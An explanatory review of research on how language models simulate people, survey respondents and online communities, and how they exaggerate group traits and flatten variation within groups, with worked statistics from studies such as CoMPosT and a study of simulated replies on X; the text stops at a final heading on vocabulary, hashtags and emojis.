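# How Faithfully AI Simulates People and Communities, and Why It Exaggerates Their Traits

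## AI stand-ins for people and what fidelity means

A large language model is a program that has learned from a vast amount of text to predict how a piece of writing continues. Because these models can write in almost any voice, researchers and companies have begun using them in place of people to fill in surveys, take part in experiments, try out software and argue with one another on simulated social networks. *Position: LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (Anthis, Liu and colleagues, 2025) defines such a simulation as the use of language modeling to produce data that a researcher can treat as if it came from human subjects. A model answers within minutes, costs a fraction of what fieldwork costs, and does not tire during long surveys. The approach has attracted investors, and *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) mentions one start-up,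 Simile, that raised $100 million, and others valued at around $1 billion. How useful the answers are depends on their fidelity, meaning how closely they match what the people represented would say or do.

### Kinds of stand-in

The best-known AI stand-in is the silicon sample, a set of model answers used in place of answers from human respondents. A researcher might give a model the age, race, party and church attendance of several thousand real Americans, one person at a time, and ask how each voted. Political scientists did this with GPT-3 in a 2022 study that most later work builds on.

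A digital twin copies one real person. Peng and colleagues built theirs by giving the model a person's answers to more than 500 earlier questions, about 128,000 characters of text, before asking it anything new. The earlier questions covered demographics, personality, cognitive ability and economic preferences, and participants took almost two and a half hours on average to answer them. Other researchers build twins from interviews or social media posts.

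Developers use simulated users as conversation partners to test or train AI assistants. *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026) reran real conversations between people and an assistant with GPT-5.4 mini in both roles, giving it a representation of the original user. A judge model then scored how faithfully the simulated user behaved.

Many such characters together form a simulated community. *CoMPosT* (Cheng, Piccardi and Yang, 2023) lists an early case in which Park and colleagues had GPT-3 write as users of various Reddit communities. In newer versions, the agents debate an issue over many rounds and may change their positions. A small mistake in one round then affects the next, a problem that *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (2026) names "simulation drift".

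Simulated people can also serve as synthetic training data, where one model learns from another's imitation of human thought or speech. Dahiya (2026), in *Mind the Gaps*, describes a commercial simulator of small merchants who take card payments. Its makers started with text that real people had published. An AI system then added to each record a "chain-of-emotion", a short account of the feelings that supposedly led the person from what they read to what they wrote. The makers trained the simulator on both the text and these accounts.

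### From a description to an answer

All of these begin with a persona prompt, an instruction that tells the model whom to imitate. It can be as short as "You are a 40-year old Hispanic man" or as long as a life story or an archive of the person's own words. *This human study did not involve human subjects* (Hullman, Broska and colleagues, 2026) outlines the usual routine for experiments, in which the researcher lists some background characteristics, describes the situation a participant would face, and asks the model how this type of person would respond.

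A language model answers from a description of a person in the same way that it continues any text. It assigns a probability to each possible next word (strictly, each token, which may be a fragment of a word), based on everything written so far. After "Can you come", the word "home" is more likely than "bananas", but after "Can you eat", "bananas" is more likely. A persona changes the probabilities in the same way. In *Out of One, Many*, Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2022) wrote a first-person backstory for each respondent, saying for instance that the speaker was conservative, a strong Republican, white and male. They ended it with the unfinished sentence "In 2016, I voted for" and recorded the probabilities that GPT-3 gave to the two candidates' names. They counted a Republican probability above one half as a Republican vote. For open questions, they sampled the model's words at random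 according to their probabilities, so the same persona could answer differently on a second run.

This procedure doesn't look up the actual person, so two respondents with the same backstory get the same probabilities, however different they are in real life.

The backstories also deal with a sampling problem. People who write on the internet are not a cross-section of voters, so a model's unprompted opinions are skewed. Write *V* for the vote and *B* for the background. The overall vote share is then

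P(V) = Σ P(V | B) · P(B),

summed over all backgrounds. The model supplies only the first factor, the chance of a vote given a background, while a representative survey supplies the second, how common each background is. The correction works to the extent that the model has the first factor right.

Researchers make several further choices before collecting any answers. In *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models*, Cummins (2025) identifies four that may affect how well a silicon sample agrees with human data: the model, its temperature (which controls how random its answers are) or reasoning effort, the amount of demographic detail, and the method of sampling answers to a questionnaire's scale.

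### Argyle and colleagues and "algorithmic fidelity"

Dahiya traces the ambition to simulate people back to the Simulmatics Corporation, founded in 1959, which sorted the American electorate into voter types, predicted how each type would respond and advised John F. Kennedy's 1960 campaign. Its attempt to model the 1962 midterm elections for the *New York Times* failed badly.

Argyle and colleagues introduced the term "algorithmic fidelity" for the degree to which the relationships among ideas, attitudes and social backgrounds in a language model mirror those in human subpopulations. They used GPT-3 to create one simulated respondent, or "silicon subject", for each human respondent in the 2012, 2016 and 2020 waves of the American National Election Studies, a long-running academic survey. The silicon subjects gave Mitt Romney 39.1% of the two-party vote in 2012, compared with 40.4% among the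 human respondents. They gave Donald Trump 43.2% in 2016, compared with 47.7%, and 47.2% in 2020, compared with 41.2%. In a harder test, the researchers supplied eleven of a respondent's survey answers and had the model fill in the twelfth. The associations between pairs of answers were close to those in the human data, on average 0.026 weaker on a scale from 0 to 1. Later writers use the term more loosely, for any match between the answers a model gives when prompted with a persona and those of the people represented.

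The researchers therefore matched groups. They wrote that they did not expect a silicon subject to give the same answer as the person it was modeled on, and that they had not evaluated this. Their vote study does report that paired votes agreed 85% to 89% of the time, but the prompt included the respondent's party and ideology. Agreement was 97% among strong partisans and 53% among pure independents in 2020, barely better than chance. Most of the agreement probably reflects how well party predicts votes in the United States, which a one-line rule could also use.

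Better models than GPT-3 have not closed the gap between silicon and human samples. *The conditional superiority of fast silicon sampling* (2026) compares two ways of drawing a silicon sample from GPT-5.4, and both produce samples that differ meaningfully from the human reference samples.

### Levels of fidelity

A simulation can be accurate at one level and inaccurate at another, and much of the disagreement about silicon samples comes from people judging them at different levels.

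The population average is the easiest to get right, because errors in opposite directions cancel. An experimental effect is a difference between two such averages, and models have a mixed record of reproducing these effects. Hullman and colleagues cite a test on 156 published studies in psychology and management in which models reproduced the direction and significance of up to 81% of the main effects. Depending on the model, they also produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that had not been significant in human samples, so a high replication rate can partly reflect a tendency to find effects whether or not they exist.

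An average doesn't show the differences between groups. Researchers at the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, report that synthetic respondents tend to exaggerate those differences and to portray some responses as nearly universal (Smith and colleagues, 2026, *How well synthetic samples replicate public opinion*).

Fidelity also depends on capturing how much people within a group differ. In *Frontiers in Making up People* (2026), the computer scientist Ben Recht jokes that a language model predicts the same answers for every fortysomething computer science professor with a blog. He is unsure whether to blame the model or the question, since a "person with demographics" is an odd thing to ask about.

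Fidelity also concerns how one person's answers relate to each other. In real populations these relationships are fairly loose, so someone who trusts the courts may or may not favor more immigration. Barrie and Cerina (2026), in *Synthetic personas distort the structure of human belief systems*, compare 28 models with the 2024 General Social Survey on 52 attitude questions, and one of their measures is how much of the variation a single underlying dimension can explain. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) built 14,000 synthetic respondents, each from the attributes of one European Social Survey participant, and asked them 15 attitude questions. The humans' answers varied along nearly ten effective dimensions and the models' along about five, so a few answers from a synthetic respondent predict more of the rest than a few answers from a person do.

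The same study shows that models can predict a group's typical answer much better than an individual's. Suchecki and Florès estimated the typical human answer for each profile. Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers correlated with this estimate at 0.59 and GPT-5-mini's at 0.55, both higher than the 0.44 for real people with those profiles. Each model's answers correlated less with those of the specific person whose profile it had received, at 0.28 for Gemini and 0.26 for GPT-5-mini.

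The last aspect of fidelity is wording and conduct, which multiple-choice questions do not measure. *Measuring the Behavioral Fidelity of Long-Horizon Human Activity Simulations* (2026) lists mismatches that earlier researchers found in simulated dialogue, including in conversational style, problem-solving strategies and the expression of emotion. For example, a simulated customer may make the same request as real customers but phrase it in a way that none of them would.

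Which level matters depends on what the simulation is for. Recht separates forecasting from measurement. A forecaster who only wants tomorrow's vote count can use any model that predicts it, even if the simulated voters don't resemble real people. A company that wants to learn about a complaint that one customer in twenty would raise needs a simulation that reproduces the variation within groups, because an accurate average would not reveal that complaint.

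### Believable and accurate

Asking whether people find a simulated answer convincing tests something different again. Argyle and colleagues had 2,873 people judge short lists of words describing Republicans or Democrats, some written by human survey respondents and some by GPT-3. The judges thought GPT-3's lists were written by humans almost as often as they did the human lists (61.2% versus 61.7%). But they guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and only 52.8% of GPT-3's, so GPT-3's lists carried less information about the people they simulated.

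The problem may be worse when the subject is unfamiliar. Cheng and colleagues point to psychological research in which people more readily believe stereotypes about groups they have little personal experience with. A reader who has never met a member of the group may find the stereotype the most lifelike portrayal.

People can overestimate how well an AI agent represents them. Fell (2026), in *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, worked with 12 people in the United Kingdom to build agents that would express their preferences about household energy. The participants corrected their agents' descriptions, tried the agents out, and mostly came to feel well represented. In a separate survey, each person and their agent then responded to the same scenarios. Agreement was mixed, and the agents were markedly more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people. The study was small, and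 few people have settled views on household energy, which may have made the agents' confident answers easier to adopt.

### Exaggeration and flattening

A simulation exaggerates a trait when it shows the trait more strongly or more often than the people it represents do. For example, a real voter might mention her party in one post out of five, while her simulation does so in every post. Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025) call this amplification of salient traits "generative exaggeration." In *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, they had models reply to political posts in place of 1,186 real users of X.

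Cheng and colleagues define a caricature as a portrayal that exaggerates the subject's defining traits in a way that sets the subject apart from others, and they turn this idea into a formal measure. A portrait that gets everything wrong is not a caricature, because nobody could recognize the subject. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024) give an example that fits this definition in *Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups*. When asked about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border, even though the question was not about disability.

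Flattening means showing the members of a group as more alike than they are. Wang and colleagues give the example of a simulation of women that loses the differences between Black and white women. The statistical sign of flattening is under-dispersion, which means that the simulated answers vary less than the human ones. Peng and colleagues check for it by dividing the standard deviation of the twins' answers by that of the humans' answers. A ratio below 1 means that the twins are under-dispersed.

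A simulation can overstate the differences between groups while understating the differences within them. In an invented example, two groups of equal size answer a yes-or-no question about a policy.

| | Real people | Simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Support in group A | 60% | 95% |
| Support in group B | 40% | 5% |
| Average support | 50% | 50% |
| Total variance | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Gap between the groups | 20 points | 90 points |
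| Variance within each group | 0.24 | 0.0475 |
| Share of variance explained by group | 4% | 81% |

For a yes-or-no answer, the variance is *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share who say yes. Within each real group, that is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Each group's average is also 0.1 away from the overall average, which adds 0.1² = 0.01, for a total of 0.25. In the simulation, the variance within each group falls to 0.95 × 0.05 = 0.0475, but the distance from the overall average grows to 0.45, which adds 0.45² = 0.2025, so the total is still 0.25. An analyst who checked only the overall average and variance would miss that the simulation had turned two mildly different groups into sharply opposed ones.

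Real simulations show the same pattern. In Suchecki and Florès's study, the full persona, which includes personal values as well as demographics, explained 19% of the variation in people's answers, compared with 70% in Gemini's and 73% in GPT-5-mini's. The stereotyping index is based on a similar comparison, between the share of variation that group membership explains in a simulation and the share it explains among real people.

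On a yes-or-no question, exaggerating gaps between groups and flattening variation within them are linked, because a simulation that gets a group's percentage right also gets its variance right. On a scale with more options, a simulation can flatten a group without exaggerating gaps. Suppose the real members of a group spread over a seven-point scale with an average of 4, and every simulated member answers 4. The simulation gets the average right and widens no gap between groups, but it removes all the variation within the group.

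In this example, the exaggerated simulation also predicts individuals' answers more accurately than the faithful one. Suppose each simulated person is paired with a real member of the same group, and the model knows nothing about that member beyond the group. A perfectly faithful simulation, with support at 60% and 40%, agrees with its human counterparts 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4). The exaggerated one agrees 59% of the time (0.95 × 0.6 + 0.05 × 0.4). Anyone who chose between them by individual accuracy would therefore pick the one that misrepresents both groups. Dahiya notes a related tension in models trained on large collections of human responses, where matching the distribution of answers more closely can make individual predictions less accurate.

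## Experiments that measure caricature in written personas

Exaggeration is easy to spot in yes-or-no answers because researchers can compare, for example, a simulated 95% with a real 60%, but free text gives them no percentages to compare. Cheng and colleagues had GPT-4 write forum posts about how to read guitar music. Writing as "a man", it praised a clear step-by-step guide. Writing as "a nonbinary person", it described an empowering journey beyond the limits of gender and said little about sheet music. A reader can see what is wrong with the second post, but a researcher with thousands of posts needs a score that detects exaggeration without penalizing a persona merely for having a point of view.

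### How CoMPosT scores a text

CoMPosT takes its name from four things that describe a simulation: context, model, persona and topic. The researcher keeps the context and the model fixed and generates three sets of text, using prompts like these:

- persona and topic: "A nonbinary person posted the following comment on health to an online forum"
- topic only: "A person posted the following comment on health to an online forum"
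- persona only: "A nonbinary person posted the following comment to an online forum"

The topic-only text is the model's default treatment of the subject, and the persona-only text is what it produces when it has nothing but the identity to go on. (The default isn't neutral. Cheng and colleagues point out that models tend to treat an unspecified "person" as Western, white and male.)

The method first checks for individuation, meaning that the persona's posts can be told apart from the default person's posts on the same topic. A program converts each post into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. Cheng and colleagues trained a classifier on 80% of the posts to tell the two sets apart and tested it on the other 20%, where guessing would be right half the time. If the classifier does no better than guessing, the method stops, since posts that can't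 be told apart from the default person's can't be caricatures. High accuracy by itself is little evidence of caricature, because real groups may also write differently about a subject.

To measure exaggeration, the researchers made two lists: words significantly more common in the persona-only text than in the topic-only text, and words significantly more common in the topic-only text. When the persona was a Black person and the topic was the removal of historic statues, the persona words included "racism", "experiences" and "together", while the topic words included "statues", "removing" and "past". They represented each word by the average embedding of the sentences it appeared in, then averaged these word embeddings within each list. Subtracting the topic average from the persona average gives an axis, V, that points from the topic toward the persona.

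Cosine similarity places a text on this axis. It is 1 if the text's embedding points in the same direction as V and 0 if the two are at right angles. Because raw cosines differ from one pairing of persona and topic to the next, the method rescales them:

exaggeration = [cos(tested text, V) − cos(topic-only text, V)] / [cos(persona-only text, V) − cos(topic-only text, V)]

Each cosine is an average over all texts of that kind. Suppose, as an invented example, that the cosine is 0.10 for the topic-only text, 0.50 for the persona-only text and 0.38 for the tested text. The score is (0.38 − 0.10) / (0.50 − 0.10) = 0.28 / 0.40 = 0.70. The tested posts are therefore 70% of the way from the topic-only text, written for no specific persona, to the persona-only text, written on no specific topic.

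### Results for GPT-4 in 2023

Cheng and colleagues used 15 personas: five racial or ethnic groups, three genders, three political positions, three ages and the plain "person". For the forum setting, they took 30 pairs of topics, each with a general and a specific wording, such as "abortion" and "should abortion be legal?". Half the pairs came from a how-to website and half from a site that lists controversial debates. For a second setting, an interview, they rewrote 30 contentious survey questions as open-ended ones. GPT-4 wrote 100 texts for every combination.

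The classifier identified every persona at better than chance. In the interviews, its average accuracy was above 95% for every persona, which made individuation useless for comparing personas. The findings are therefore based on the exaggeration score.

General topics scored higher than specific ones, and uncontroversial topics higher than controversial ones. The five highest-scoring topics were health, philosophy and religion, education and communications, relationships, and finance and business. The researchers also tried five degrees of specificity within health, from the single word "health" to a detailed question about the best thing the writer had done for their mental health in a dark period. The score fell as the wording became more specific, probably because a one-word topic leaves the model little to write about except the persona.

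In the forum, the nonbinary, Black, Hispanic, Middle Eastern and conservative personas scored highest. In the interviews, the 80-year-old persona replaced the Black persona in the top five. The "man" and "woman" personas scored lowest. Moving the forum topics into the interview format and the survey questions into the forum left the pattern much the same, so the format alone doesn't explain it.

All of these results come from one 2023 model, which newer models have since replaced. The choice was reasonable at the time because the researchers found older and open-source models worse at the task. But the scores don't measure how much a current model exaggerates.

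### What the score misses

The CoMPosT experiment included no text written by the people GPT-4 was imitating. The method compares a model with its own defaults, so the experiment gives no human score to set beside a result of 0.70. Real nonbinary people posting about health might score 0.05 or 0.40 on the same axis. Without knowing their score, a researcher can say that identity dominates the simulated posts, but not that it does so more than in real posts.

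The persona-only text can also be a poor baseline for measuring caricature. When GPT-4 wrote as a woman without being given a topic, it produced product reviews, including an enthusiastic one of a new vacuum cleaner. The words that defined the woman persona therefore included "vacuum", "cleaner" and "suction". A simulated woman's post about holidays gets a low caricature score because it doesn't resemble a vacuum cleaner review, even though the reviews reflect an old stereotype about women and housework. Cheng and colleagues report this failure themselves.

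The man persona seems to have a similar problem. Its defining words included "laptop", "battery" and "performance", which have little to do with being a man. So the low scores for men and women are weaker evidence than the high score for nonbinary people, whose defining words ("gender", "identity", "binary") do relate to that identity.

The vacuum cleaner example also shows how a stereotype differs from a caricature. A stereotype is a generalization about a social category, such as that women do the cleaning, and a text can contain one without exaggerating its subject's defining traits. The contented vacuum owner is a stereotype with a low caricature score. The nonbinary guitarist is closer to the reverse. It isn't very insulting to assume that a nonbinary person has thought about gender, but a guitarist who brings gender up in posts about sheet music, cars and funerals is a caricature. An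 audit that tests for only one will miss cases of the other.

### Personas next to real self-descriptions

For *A Tale of Two Identities*, Narayanan Venkit, Li and colleagues (2026) collected the human text that CoMPosT lacks. They asked 141 people in the United States six open questions, such as "Please describe yourself" and "Please describe your average day", and excluded 15 whose answers a detection tool flagged as probably AI-written. They then had GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek v2.5 answer the same questions as each of the remaining 126 people. Each model received four versions of the persona prompt per person, ranging from race alone to a full profile with age, gender, occupation, nationality and relationship status, for a total of 1,512 simulated personas.

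In the 2025 preprint, Narayanan Venkit and colleagues print some of the answers side by side. One participant, a Black woman in her early fifties who managed engineering projects, wrote about raising five children alone, volunteering as a patient advocate, and spending too much time in doctors' offices because of a weak immune system. GPT-4o, given her full profile, wrote about the resilience she had needed as the only woman and person of color in the room. She could plausibly have said this, but she didn't mention it.

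The word counts show the same tendency across the whole collection. The researchers looked for "marked" words, which are significantly more common in one group's text than in a reference group's. They used White personas as the reference. The marked words for simulated Hispanic personas included "abuela", "salsa", "arroz" and "heritage", while those for real Hispanic participants included "technical", "science", "design" and "playing".

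Two further measures use embeddings. Diversity is the average distance between two texts from the same group. Novelty is based on the gap between that average and the average for the whole collection, so it rises when groups form separate clusters. (As printed, the diversity formula can't produce averages much above 1, so the scores are only good for comparison with each other.) With race as the only information in the prompt, the results were:

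| Group | Diversity, models | Diversity, people | Novelty, models | Novelty, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 1.684 | 1.917 | 0.060 | 0.007 |
| Black | 1.388 | 1.878 | 0.172 | 0.015 |
| Hispanic | 1.190 | 1.974 | 0.246 | 0.051 |
| Asian | 1.110 | 1.857 | 0.290 | 0.036 |
| American Indian | 1.101 | 1.905 | 0.334 | 0.015 |

The real participants' texts were about equally varied in every group. The models came fairly close to that variety for White personas but wrote less varied texts for every other group. The novelty columns are not independent evidence, because a group with little internal variety automatically ends up further from the overall average. They do show that the real self-descriptions differed little by race.

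Expanding the profile from race alone to all six attributes closed roughly a third of the gap in diversity between models and people, and about 40% of the gap in novelty.

The simulated answers were also more cheerful. On one automatic measure of positive sentiment, the Hispanic personas scored 0.81 and the Hispanic participants 0.48, while the White personas scored 0.77 and the White participants 0.59. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) reports that character profiles also become more positive as a model adds detail, with frequent use of "proud", "community" and "heritage". Positive wording makes the problem harder to catch, because a filter that looks for hostile language won't flag it.

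The comparison isn't entirely even, because the prompt told the model its race while the people were just asked to describe themselves. Some of the difference may come from the model treating race as an instruction. The participants were also paid survey-takers who had 30 minutes and were told to write at least 500 words per question. Few people can write 3,000 words in half an hour, and rushed writing tends to be plainer, which probably explains part of the gap in style. Time pressure is less likely to explain the difference in the use of words like "abuela". Only two participants were nonbinary, so the study can't test the nonbinary persona, which did worst under CoMPosT.

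Penn State's press release, *Chatbots overemphasize sociodemographic stereotypes, researchers report*, describes this same experiment, though it is easy to mistake for a report on a second one. Its main example is a chatbot playing a 50-year-old Black woman who talks about gospel music, tough love, social justice and natural hair care. According to the preprint, that text came from the prompt that gave only her race, and the model made up her job as a teacher. The example fairly represents what a prompt with so little detail produces, but it makes the models look worse than they did with a full profile.

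### Personas that mention everything they were given

Models can caricature a persona even when it includes no social identity. In *Controlling and Assessing Appropriate Persona Use in LLM-based Dialogue Generation*, Shin, Lee and Lim (2026) studied personas made of everyday facts such as hobbies. They gave Llama 3.1, Qwen2.5, DeepSeek and GPT-4.1 a conversation partner's latest remark and varied which facts the model received. If the remark was unrelated to all of the facts, a sensible reply would mention none of them.

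The models tended to mention persona facts anyway. On a score for irrelevant or excessive use of the persona, replies to such remarks averaged 0.60 when the model had no persona, 0.82 when it had one irrelevant fact and 0.90 when it had the full list. The score appears to be high even without a persona, so the increase matters more than the level. Shin and colleagues suggest that training teaches models to satisfy every condition in a prompt, so they treat a fact about the speaker as an instruction to mention it. In their tests, the replies with the most overuse also scored highest on the usual measures of persona consistency, so developers who select models by those measures are favoring caricature.

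Self-introductions show the same pattern. Xiao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Chameleon's Limit*, wrote 1,144 personas with 26 attributes each and had eight models introduce themselves as these characters. They checked the introductions for five of the attributes: gender, country, political ideology, age and social class. On average, each appeared explicitly in 69% of Qwen3-32B's introductions and 60% of Llama-3.1-8B's. The study has no human introductions for comparison, but people don't often mention their social class when they introduce themselves to a stranger.

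The same personas also filled in a personality questionnaire. Each persona had a low, neutral or high level of every trait, and the models that followed these assignments most closely also produced the largest differences between the high and low personas' scores. Every model whose answers correlated above 0.9 with the assigned levels had a gap of more than six standard deviations, and Qwen3-32B's was 13.7. Xiao and colleagues contrast this with human research, where a difference of two standard deviations between groups counts as huge, but that comparison is too harsh because ordinary groups, such as men and women, aren't sorted by the trait itself. If a trait follows a bell curve, the top and bottom thirds of the population differ by about four standard deviations on this measure. Compared with that, a gap of six is a moderate exaggeration, though 13.7 is still extreme.

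The exaggeration also depends on the task. A model can exaggerate a persona's politics in an introduction, but when the personas judged 131 moral scenarios, their assigned politics explained at most 0.5% of the variation in any model's answers.

*Eval4Sim* (Bao, Perez and colleagues, 2026) compared simulated conversations with human ones and reached a more favorable result. Its test gives a search program a persona description and has it find the matching conversation among as many as 1,000 others. If the program succeeds more often with simulated conversations than with human ones, the simulated speakers are showing their traits too much, and if it succeeds less often, they are showing them too little. Gemma 3 12B came within 1.7% of the human pattern and Qwen3 30B within 2.6%. Two older synthetic collections differed from it by 19% and 16%, largely because their speakers showed too little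 of the persona.

The findings of Shin and colleagues and Bao and colleagues can both be right, although they look contradictory because both used PersonaChat, a collection of conversations in which people played assigned characters. A model may reveal about as much of the persona over a whole conversation as a human player does, yet bring it up at the wrong moments. The human players also set a standard that is easy to match, since someone just given a list of hobbies will probably mention them more than a person talking about their own life would.

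### Rating groups instead of speaking for them

Models distort groups differently when they describe them from the outside. *Quantifying Risk of Epistemic Harm from the Use of AI Surrogates* (Arif Khan, Sivakumar and colleagues) compared how 193 people and five open-source models rated 50 intersectional groups, which combine several identities, such as Black, gay, transgender women. The models rated historically marginalized groups more negatively than the people did, and White, heterosexual, cisgender men more positively.

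The researchers measured the mismatch with the Wasserstein distance, the average amount the models' ratings would have to shift to match the distribution of human ratings. The average distance was 1.5 to 2 times a baseline of about 0.32 that they calculated within the human data, so it exceeded ordinary noise among the raters. They also compared how well each model matched people's ratings of different groups. For all five models, the ratio between groups on disability, race, nationality, language and socioeconomic status fell below four-fifths, a common threshold for unequal treatment.

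These negative ratings come from a different task than the glowing self-descriptions in the study by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues. A model expresses pride and resilience when it speaks as a member of a group, but gives the group lower marks than people do when asked to rate it. A developer who checks only the self-descriptions could conclude that the model is, if anything, too positive. The human baseline also means something different here, because the raters supplied their own stereotypes. A model that matched their ratings perfectly would reproduce public prejudice and could still be wrong about the groups.

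Stereotypes can also lead a model to infer an identity from a trait. In *The Personality Trap*, Amidei, Ferreira and colleagues (2026) gave five models answers to personality questionnaires and had them invent people to match. By default, the models favored young, educated, white, heterosexual Westerners. When the researchers set psychoticism, a trait associated with coldness and aggression, to its maximum, several models produced too many nonbinary and LGBTQ+ characters. CoMPosT would not detect this, because the researcher chooses the identity in advance.

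### Whether newer models do better

None of these experiments reran the 2023 prompts on a current model, so there is no direct before-and-after comparison. Even the 2026 paper by Narayanan Venkit and colleagues tested models released in 2024.

*The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (Lutz, Sen and colleagues, 2025) is the closest thing to a follow-up. It had five open models write self-descriptions and social media bios for 15 combinations of race and gender. Nonbinary personas again did worst, with the most marked words and the least variety, and Middle Eastern and Hispanic personas did worse than those of other ethnic groups. These groups overlap heavily with the 2023 list, although the study used a different measure and models from different companies. Like CoMPosT, it compares a model's personas with each other and not with people's writing.

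They also found that simulated Hispanic people sometimes answered English questions in another language, which had not happened in GPT-4's forum posts. This occurred in up to 10.5% of cases, compared with at most 0.8% for any other group. The rate depended heavily on the prompt's wording. OLMo-2-32B wrote nearly all of its Hispanic self-descriptions in a language other than English when the prompt asked it to think of, for example, "a Hispanic woman", but none when the prompt gave the same facts as answers in an interview. A single score for a model can therefore hide large differences between prompts.

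Larger models did not do better in this study. Llama-3.3-70B and Gemma-3-27B, two of the largest, had the most marked words and the least variety, while OLMo-2-7B, the smallest, did best. Xiao and colleagues' figures show a similar tendency within the Qwen3 family, where the share of introductions that stated an assigned attribute rose from 62% in the smallest model to 69% in the largest. Larger models follow instructions better, which could make the caricature worse if they treat a persona as a list of instructions.

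The main evidence of improvement is Bao and colleagues' search test, which covers hobbies and pets but not race or gender. The broadest test of stereotypes is Giskard's *StereoTales*, which analyzed more than 650,000 stories written by 23 frontier models in ten languages. It found over 1,500 statistically significant associations between demographic groups and other attributes, and 247 people judged how harmful these were. Every model produced some harmful associations. The associations also changed with the language of the prompt, so a model that passes a check in English may fail in another language.

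## Simulated replies compared with real users' replies on X

Most experiments on written personas lack text by the specific people the model is imitating. In the study by Nudo and colleagues, every simulated reply can be compared with a real user's reply to the same post. From a public collection of 21 million interactions on X about the 2024 US presidential election, the researchers picked 1,186 users with at least 50 earlier posts. They then had six models answer the posts that these users had answered in 3,893 real replies. They used a larger and a smaller model from each of three families: Gemini 2.0 Flash and Gemma 3 from Google; two sizes of Mistral; and DeepSeek V3 and a small version of DeepSeek V2.

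Each model imitated each user under two conditions. In the first, it received only the user's political leaning, as a number from −1 (left) to 1 (right). In the second, it received the username, the bio and 30 of the user's past posts, and had to infer the user's politics from these. Both prompts set a limit of 100 characters for the reply.

In one thread, someone scolded voters who were protesting against Joe Biden, and the real user replied with a warning not to vote for Biden. Given the user's past posts, Gemma 3 generated a reply that began with "Exactly!", as if agreeing with the scolding, and then attacked the "radical left" and "Sleepy Joe". This reply matched the user's politics but didn't fit the post it was answering.

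### Political leaning

Nudo and colleagues estimated each user's political leaning by running a classifier over 50 of the user's posts. Each post scored +1 if it supported the Republicans, −1 if it supported the Democrats and 0 if it explicitly supported neither, and the scores were then averaged. Users with an average above 0.25 counted as Republican, those below −0.25 as Democratic, and the rest as neutral. A user with 13 pro-Republican posts and 37 neutral ones would therefore count as Republican, since 13/50 = 0.26.

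The same classifier labeled the replies. When DeepSeek V3 was given only a user's political leaning, about 45% of its replies for Republican users were pro-Republican. Adding the user's past posts raised that share to 95%. For neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13% when past posts were added.

The 95% might seem like a success, but real Republicans don't support their party in every post. The researchers' measure of "ideological consistency" allows for this. If *C* is the user's group (−1, 0 or 1) and *s* is the label of a reply, then

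consistency = 1 − average of |*C* − *s*| / 2.

For a Republican user, a pro-Republican reply costs nothing, a neutral one costs half a point and a pro-Democratic one costs a full point. The user with 13 pro-Republican posts and 37 neutral ones would score 1 − (37 × 0.5)/50 = 0.63 on those posts. An imitator that supported the party every time would score 1, which would make it more consistently Republican than the person. The score to aim for is the human one, and anything above it is exaggeration. (The measure is less sensitive for neutral users, because a partisan reply in either direction costs only half a point and the score can't fall below 0.5.)

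With past posts, the simulated partisans were generally more consistent than the real ones, most clearly for the larger Mistral and DeepSeek models. Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to the real users. The paper's supplementary counts, added up here across the political groups, show the same pattern for the three larger models:

| Source of replies | Pro-Democratic | Neutral | Pro-Republican | Hashtags | Emojis |
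|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real users | 782 | 1,877 | 1,234 | 97 | 1,239 |
| DeepSeek V3, leaning only | 580 | 2,116 | 1,197 | 2,254 | 1,181 |
| DeepSeek V3, past posts | 2,468 | 293 | 1,130 | 2,280 | 3,869 |
| Mistral 123B, leaning only | 841 | 2,225 | 826 | 885 | 716 |
| Mistral 123B, past posts | 2,374 | 516 | 1,003 | 1,622 | 3,002 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, leaning only | 1,953 | 1,151 | 788 | 905 | 582 |
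| Gemini 2.0 Flash, past posts | 1,640 | 1,407 | 844 | 279 | 2,698 |

Almost half of the real replies were neutral. When DeepSeek V3 was given only a user's political leaning, 54% of its replies were neutral, compared with 8% when it was given the user's past posts. The prompt with less information therefore produced more accurate totals, but partly by accident. Most models given only a leaning wrote replies from across the political spectrum whatever that leaning was, so individual replies often didn't fit the users being simulated. Including past posts corrected this mismatch but made nearly all the replies partisan.

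### Toxicity

Nudo and colleagues scored each reply with Perspective API, a widely used classifier that rates from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to drive people out of a discussion. They counted a reply as toxic if it scored above 0.6, and about 5% of the real replies did. Every model wrote few toxic replies when given only a political leaning. Toxic replies became more common when the models were given past posts, and the two Google models exceeded the human rate.

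A fixed cutoff is the same for a polite user and an abusive one, so the researchers also compared each reply with the 30 posts in its prompt. A reply's rank is the percentage of those posts whose toxicity score is the same or lower. If 24 of the 30 posts score the same or lower, the rank is 80.

If a model imitated a user faithfully, the toxicity ranks of its replies would spread evenly from 0 to 100, however rude the user is. Each reply would reflect the same habits as the user's 30 posts, so if all 31 texts were sorted by toxicity, the reply would be equally likely to land in any position. Over many replies, the average rank would be 50, and the simulated reply would be the most toxic of the 31 texts about 3% of the time (1 in 31).

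For nearly all the models, most of the ranks were above 50. The Google models' ranks were fairly even except for a sharp peak at 100, so these models often stayed within the user's range but too often went beyond the worst post they had been shown. The Mistral models' ranks clustered in a hump because these models avoided both extremes. Real people are sometimes much calmer or much angrier than usual, so the Mistral models understated how much one person's tone varies.

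The ranks are weaker evidence of exaggeration than they look, because Nudo and colleagues report them only for the models. People may be ruder when they answer a political post than in their average post, in which case their real replies would also rank above 50. Ranking the real replies the same way would have settled this. A reply can also rank high without being offensive. If all 30 posts score below 0.05, a reply that scores 0.10 gets a rank of 100, although few readers would object to it.

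### Vocabulary, hashtags and emojis

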